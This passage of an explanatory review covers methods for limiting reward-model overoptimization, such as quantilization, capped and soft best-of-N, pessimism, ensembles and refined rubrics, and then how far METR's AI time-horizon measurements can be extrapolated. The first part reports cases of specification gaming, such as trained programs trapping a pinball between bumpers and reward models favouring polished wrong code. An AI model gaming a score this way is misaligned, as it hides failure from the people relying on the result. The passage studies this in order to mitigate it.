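The limit protects less when harmful answers are more common in the base distribution. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 is harmful, a hundredfold increase makes it one in ten. The top fraction can also be too narrow. In the earlier example, the reward model's top 1% of answers were correct only 20% of the time, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do no better. With q = 0.2, it would be correct 73% of the time, slightly more than the 71% from the best choice of N.

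Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If harm requires three particular actions in a row, and the user quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.01, the harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for multi-step decisions and a polynomial-time algorithm for computing it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the guarantee in terms of errors in the score. If the score never underestimates an action, and overestimates the base distribution's actions by k on average, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. This bound fails if the score can also be far too low. For example, if the score is 1,000 too high for half of the ordinary actions and 1,000 too low for the other half, the average error is zero, but every action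 in the top 1% could be one whose score is too high. In that case, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Programs trained to maximize the score gamed all three tasks, for instance by trapping the pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these programs on all three tasks, but one clearly beat simple imitation of the recordings only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

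### Limiting the search

A simpler way to select less strictly is to draw fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing the number of candidates, N, when users know the true value of some answers. For each pair of reward model and task, they split the prompts into two halves. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scored of 32 answers were correct less often than average. If so, they found the N with the best accuracy on that half and used it as a cap on the other half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

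The cap raised accuracy by an average of only 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs, because it changed nothing for most of them. On the six Python pairs with bad tails, the gain was 9.2 points. For most of those six, the best N was 1, so applying the cap meant ignoring the reward model. The procedure also gives no assurance about searches through more than 32 answers.

Soft best-of-N keeps all the candidates and picks one at random, giving an answer at percentile u a probability proportional to e^(λu). With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. When Gui and colleagues chose λ using half the prompts and tested it on the other half, scores rose by 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six bad pairs, about the same as with the cap.

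HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best N or λ more directly. The user supplies a one-off set of answers with their scores and either their true values or the verdicts of a more expensive judge. The algorithm converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which slightly stronger selection neither raises nor lowers the average true value. That setting is the best if the average has a single peak.

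In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers and reversed the relation between score and true value in the top 5%. Soft best-of-N with the best λ gave an average true value 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 upwards. They also tested small reward models trained on another reward model's preferences, after deliberately making a quarter of those preferences wrong. When such a model's scores were always at odds with the true values, the best setting was λ = 0.

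### Penalizing unlikely choices

In best-of-N, a larger N gives more chances to draw a good answer, but it also takes the search further into the tail, where the scores may be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate these two effects with a method called inference-time pessimism. It gives an answer with score S the weight

w = max(0, (S − c)/β)

and picks answers with probability proportional to their weight. The user sets β, and the algorithm finds the cutoff c that makes the average weight 1.

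If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the weight rises in a straight line from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at a score of 1. The highest-scored answers become ten times as likely as before, no matter how many candidates are drawn.

This limits how much the errors can matter. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the scores over the original chatbot's answers. The average error among the chosen answers is at most

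√(average of w²) × ε,

where the average is also over the original answers. In the example this is 2.6ε, however many candidates the user draws. For best-of-N it is about √(N/2) × ε, or 64ε when N is 8,192.

The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average of w² minus 1. Like the KL divergence, it measures how far the selection departs from the original chatbot. It is much more sensitive to answers that have become vastly more likely, because it averages w over the new answers, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of w. The earlier chatbot that gave an answer with an enormous score once in 100,000 times had a KL divergence of only 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so even a loose limit on χ² would rule it out.

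Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this measure. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true value over the original answers, and measure both in standard deviations. If selection raises the average score by a, the average true value rises by at least

(a − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

On the entrance exam, ρ is 0.8. Picking the best of ten applicants raises the average score by 1.54 standard deviations, with a χ² of 4.3, so the true value must rise by at least 0.37 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the errors. With normal errors, it would rise by 1.23. Beyond about 20 applicants, the lower bound is negative, so the guarantee no longer rules out a loss. A limit on the KL divergence gives no such guarantee, as the example of the chatbot with the rare enormous score showed.

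Huang and colleagues prove that pessimism with the right β falls short of the best possible result by at most an amount proportional to ε, and that no method can guarantee a better rate. Best-of-N can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. If ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are 0.01 for pessimism and 0.046 for best-of-N, ignoring constants. But the right β depends on quantities that the user may not know.

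The practical gains were mixed. The table shows how much, in per cent, each method improved on the accuracy of a single answer when the chatbot Phi-3-Mini solved school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

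Only the OASST difference is clearly too large to be chance. Across these and two other sets of problems, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not significant. The comparisons also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but fixed N at 8,192 instead of using the best N.

Best-of-Tails, a method by Hsu and colleagues, sets the degree of caution separately for each prompt. It takes scores between 0 and 1 and uses the highest ones to estimate a number κ. The share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), so 1% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 1, and 10% do when κ = 2. Using only the very highest scores makes the estimate noisy, but using more of them brings in answers from the bulk, where the formula may not hold. The method then uses the estimate to set where its selection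 rule lies between best-of-N and pessimism.

This doesn't require answers whose true values are known, which makes it easier to use but also limits what it can detect. The spread of the top scores, a simpler measure of the same kind, did not predict the failures described earlier.

### Asking several reward models

Using several reward models can make selection safer, because when one overrates an answer, another may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained several reward models and selected answers by the lowest of their scores, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In the paper's tests, this reduced the damage from overoptimization.

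The benefit of combining reward models depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models badly overrates one wrong answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all five will badly overrate only one wrong answer in ten billion. If all five overrate the same answers, using the lowest of their scores is no safer than using a single model. Shared errors also limit averaging. When the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging a thousand removes just under 50%.

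*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensemble members share errors, so ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Gui and colleagues' results suggest that reward models from different developers can share errors too. The six reward models that failed on Python programs came from five model families, yet all six favoured polished wrong programs. An ensemble of them would probably have picked many of the same wrong programs.

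### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Another approach is to make the scores more accurate at the top. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model mainly has to rank the best answers correctly. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model produces the right set of scores, though possibly for the wrong answers. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true value of the trained chatbot's answers is a weighted average over all answers, with an answer at score percentile u weighted in proportion to e^(u/β).

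With β = 0.02, training changes the chatbot about as much as best-of-50 does. If the scores are perfect, its answers average the 98th percentile of true value. A reward model that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers still ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and training with it gives practically the same result. One that reverses the order of the better half also ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but it brings the average down to the 52nd percentile, hardly better than no training.

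The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover reward models that overrate some wrong answers because they are polished.

To rank the best answers more accurately, a reward model needs examples of excellent answers, which the chatbot being trained rarely produces. Developers can take them from stronger chatbots, but the reward model may then learn those chatbots' style instead of what makes their answers good. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to an ordinary reward model's training data and saw no improvement, though they note that other researchers have succeeded with up to 20 million examples.

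Zhang and colleagues instead scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, the researchers scored a pool of answers, took the top two and asked GPT-4.1 to turn the differences between them into new criteria. In one case, two excellent answers to a medical question had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers met.

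They then trained the Qwen3-8B-Base model on rubrics refined with different answers. The table shows how often the trained model beat a finished version of the same model on health questions, and how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better of two answers.

| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Wins on health questions | Agreement on stronger answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
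|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good chatbot | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from an excellent chatbot | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from an excellent chatbot | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several excellent chatbots | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Agreement could fall below 50% because the researchers counted ties as wrong. Refining the rubrics with excellent answers mainly improved the ranking of stronger answers, in line with the theory's recommendation, and the trained model won more often. The last row fits less well because wins rose while agreement on stronger answers fell by 1.3 points, though a drop of that size on 1,000 prompts could be chance. Rare variants similarly improved polygenic score predictions much more at the extremes than overall.

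GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the wins partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Better evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark based on experts' criteria, where the score rose from 0.300 with unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones. Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Quality peaked early in training and then fell quickly with unrefined rubrics, and declined only late in a long run with the best ones.

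### The price of caution

All of these remedies except better data on the tail give up some of the gain when the highest score is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this loss to be too large for AI agents, because weaker optimization restricts everything they plan and do.

The entrance exam example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose 10,000 applicants compete for one scholarship, and a scanner may have misread ten random answer sheets and given each 1,000 marks. The table shows the winner's average true value under three rules.

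| Rule | Scanner works | Scanner misreads ten sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 746 | 500 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 671 | 656 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 612 | 611 |

Picking from the top 1% loses 75 marks if the scanner works and gains 156 if it does not, so the college should do it only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about one in three. That threshold would be much lower if a wrong choice could do serious harm instead of wasting a scholarship. But if the college re-marks the 20 highest-scored sheets by hand, it will find any that were misread and can give the scholarship to the highest genuine scorer, whose true value averages 746 whether or not the scanner is faulty.

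## How far can measurements of AI capability be extrapolated?

Tests of AI models are now too easy to tell the best models apart, and re-scoring the top results doesn't fix this. The best-known chart of AI progress, from the research nonprofit METR, shows that the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. People use it to judge how models would do on tasks longer than any in the test, how capable models will be in a year or two, and how well they can do other kinds of work. The evidence is much better for some of these extrapolations than for others.

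### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is not how long the model can work on its own, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

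METR's task set of early 2026 contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from about a second to 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. When it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

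Each model then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with task length t along a logistic curve, which means that the odds of success are

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

A task of length h gives odds of 1, or a 50% chance, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4, which gives

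80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's results in March 2026 correspond to an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/0.6), which is about 10, so it is about 71 minutes.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

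### Where the tasks run out

METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human completion times for only 5 of those 31, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

Opus 4.6 was already near the limit of what the task set could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The point where a model's success rate crosses 50% is easy to locate when the model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. But the set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks clearly beyond the model,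 its estimated horizon depended heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve and on its results on much easier tasks.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures in the real data flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

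Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% estimate. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its own fitting, and the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks made at least as much difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks where it had done much better than its predecessor. Anthropic, its developer, told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

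### Overestimated tasks

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of regression to the mean, most of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

It is hard to say by how much the time horizon estimates are too high. When Barry counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Barry also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much this raised the horizon of Opus 4.6, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. However, the method is itself an extrapolation, and Barry could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

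Ignoring people's failed attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimates. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The true horizon of a top model could therefore be well above or well below the published one.

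### Why there is no 99% horizon

Some work is worth automating only if the AI almost always succeeds, so a 99% horizon would be useful. With odds of 99 and a β of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. But that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and the data are too sparse to check the curve at that level of success.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the method, wrote that a real measurement would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR has 228 tasks in all. With 300 tasks in a band, a model whose true success rate is 99% would fail about three on average and have a 5% chance of failing none.

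Almost all of the tasks would also have to be valid. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect model scores 98%, so the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. The tasks must also include the kinds of cases that would make the model fail in real use. If a dangerous kind of case is missing, the test results won't reveal the gap, and the same is true of forecasts of rare chatbot failures.

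METR expects time horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two grow at similar rates. That may well be right, but people can't determine from a growth rate alone which tasks they can safely hand over today.

### Is a longer task always a harder one?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of length with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as length increases, and used the same curve for every model.

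The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this set is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by leaving some of METR's 79 task families out of the fit and predicting the results for those families. The spline did better than a straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis hardly changes the estimates that people argue about most.

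Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that if longer tasks are added, difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off there, a small improvement in AI could take the horizon from a day to a month. If it rises more steeply, a large improvement might barely move the horizon. An analyst who assumes a straight line would not notice either change.

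Length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to split between several people, while a project that would take one person a year almost always consists of smaller pieces. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them in parallel. If most long software projects can be split up in a similar way, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks splitting projects up probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

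Kwa adds that all METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no such feedback, so results on them can't show which meaning is right.

### Extending the trend to later dates

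The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task is half as long as listed, every model's horizon is also half as long, but the doubling time stays the same.

Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect over such a wide range. Suppose the one-minute tasks have the right lengths, but the overestimate grows steadily until tasks listed at 16 hours really take 8. Correcting this would change a doubling time of 4 months to about 4.4 months. The effect on estimates of recent progress could be larger. If all of the overestimate arises above one hour, a listed rise from 1 hour to 16 hours is three doublings instead of four. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham,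 a colleague at METR, with pointing out that errors in the long tasks, few of which have measured human completion times, could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

The doubling time also depends on when the trend line starts. The table shows METR's estimates for the original and the enlarged task sets. The last two columns extend each trend to the end of 2026, starting from a horizon of 5 hours in mid-January, roughly that of the best model METR had measured by then.

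| Trend since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | End of 2026, original tasks | End of 2026, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 22 hours | 32 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 47 hours | 77 hours |

On January 14, two weeks before METR published its results for the enlarged set, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a prediction for the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

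In February METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and more than half of that had apparently happened within weeks. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the estimate had an enormous uncertainty interval. The long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved were more persuasive, as were some much larger projects, such as a C compiler, that AI agents had written from precise specifications. By March 5 Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

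On November 20, METR published a longer test, with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

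If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast with almost six weeks of the year left. But it was less than half the March guess, which may turn out to be too high. The January forecast was too low because it stayed close to the long-run average. METR made a similar error when its original extrapolation put a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months, or by about the middle of 2027. Forecasting from the slower trend assumes that the recent speed-up won't last, so it may be less cautious than it looks.

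A forecast can also assume too much acceleration. Kwa describes a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on the strength of this effect. Changing that assumption alone moves the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. But that comparison covers only the past, and several curves that fit the past data could diverge later.

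Longer forecasts rely on more assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability scale. The best models' score rose by about 0.55 points a year, and a model's score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85). Extrapolating from GPT-5's score of 2.65 in August 2025 with the paper's formulas gives a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, which matches the reported horizon of one work week.

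Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028, which gave a score of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate and that the relation between score and horizon still holds as horizons grow to more than 600 times GPT-5's. They call the forecast naive because it ignores the factors that have been driving the trend and might slow it down.

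### Other kinds of work

The same model can have very different horizons in different kinds of work. Kwa reports that models have fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but that their horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen. METR found similar exponential growth across the domains it compared, so the growth rate has carried over to other work much better than the horizon itself.

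Those comparisons are weaker evidence about work that a program can't mark. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest problems to put in a test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

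For this reason Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

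Newsroom America also reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be above the bar without being useful. Either way, the grades suggest that models are improving at this task, but they are too coarse to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.

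Some of the most pessimistic figures come from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. The resulting ratios of 133 and 177 imply that the 80% horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

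OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from a general capability index, not measured on long tasks. Real requests can also be impossible to fulfil as written. If more than a fifth of them are, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon, just as broken test tasks would rule out a 99% horizon.

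Whether the gap is growing matters more than its current size. If it stays at 33-fold, which is about five doublings, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the difference persists, the delay will keep growing, and the benchmark trend won't show when AI can do the same work inside a company.
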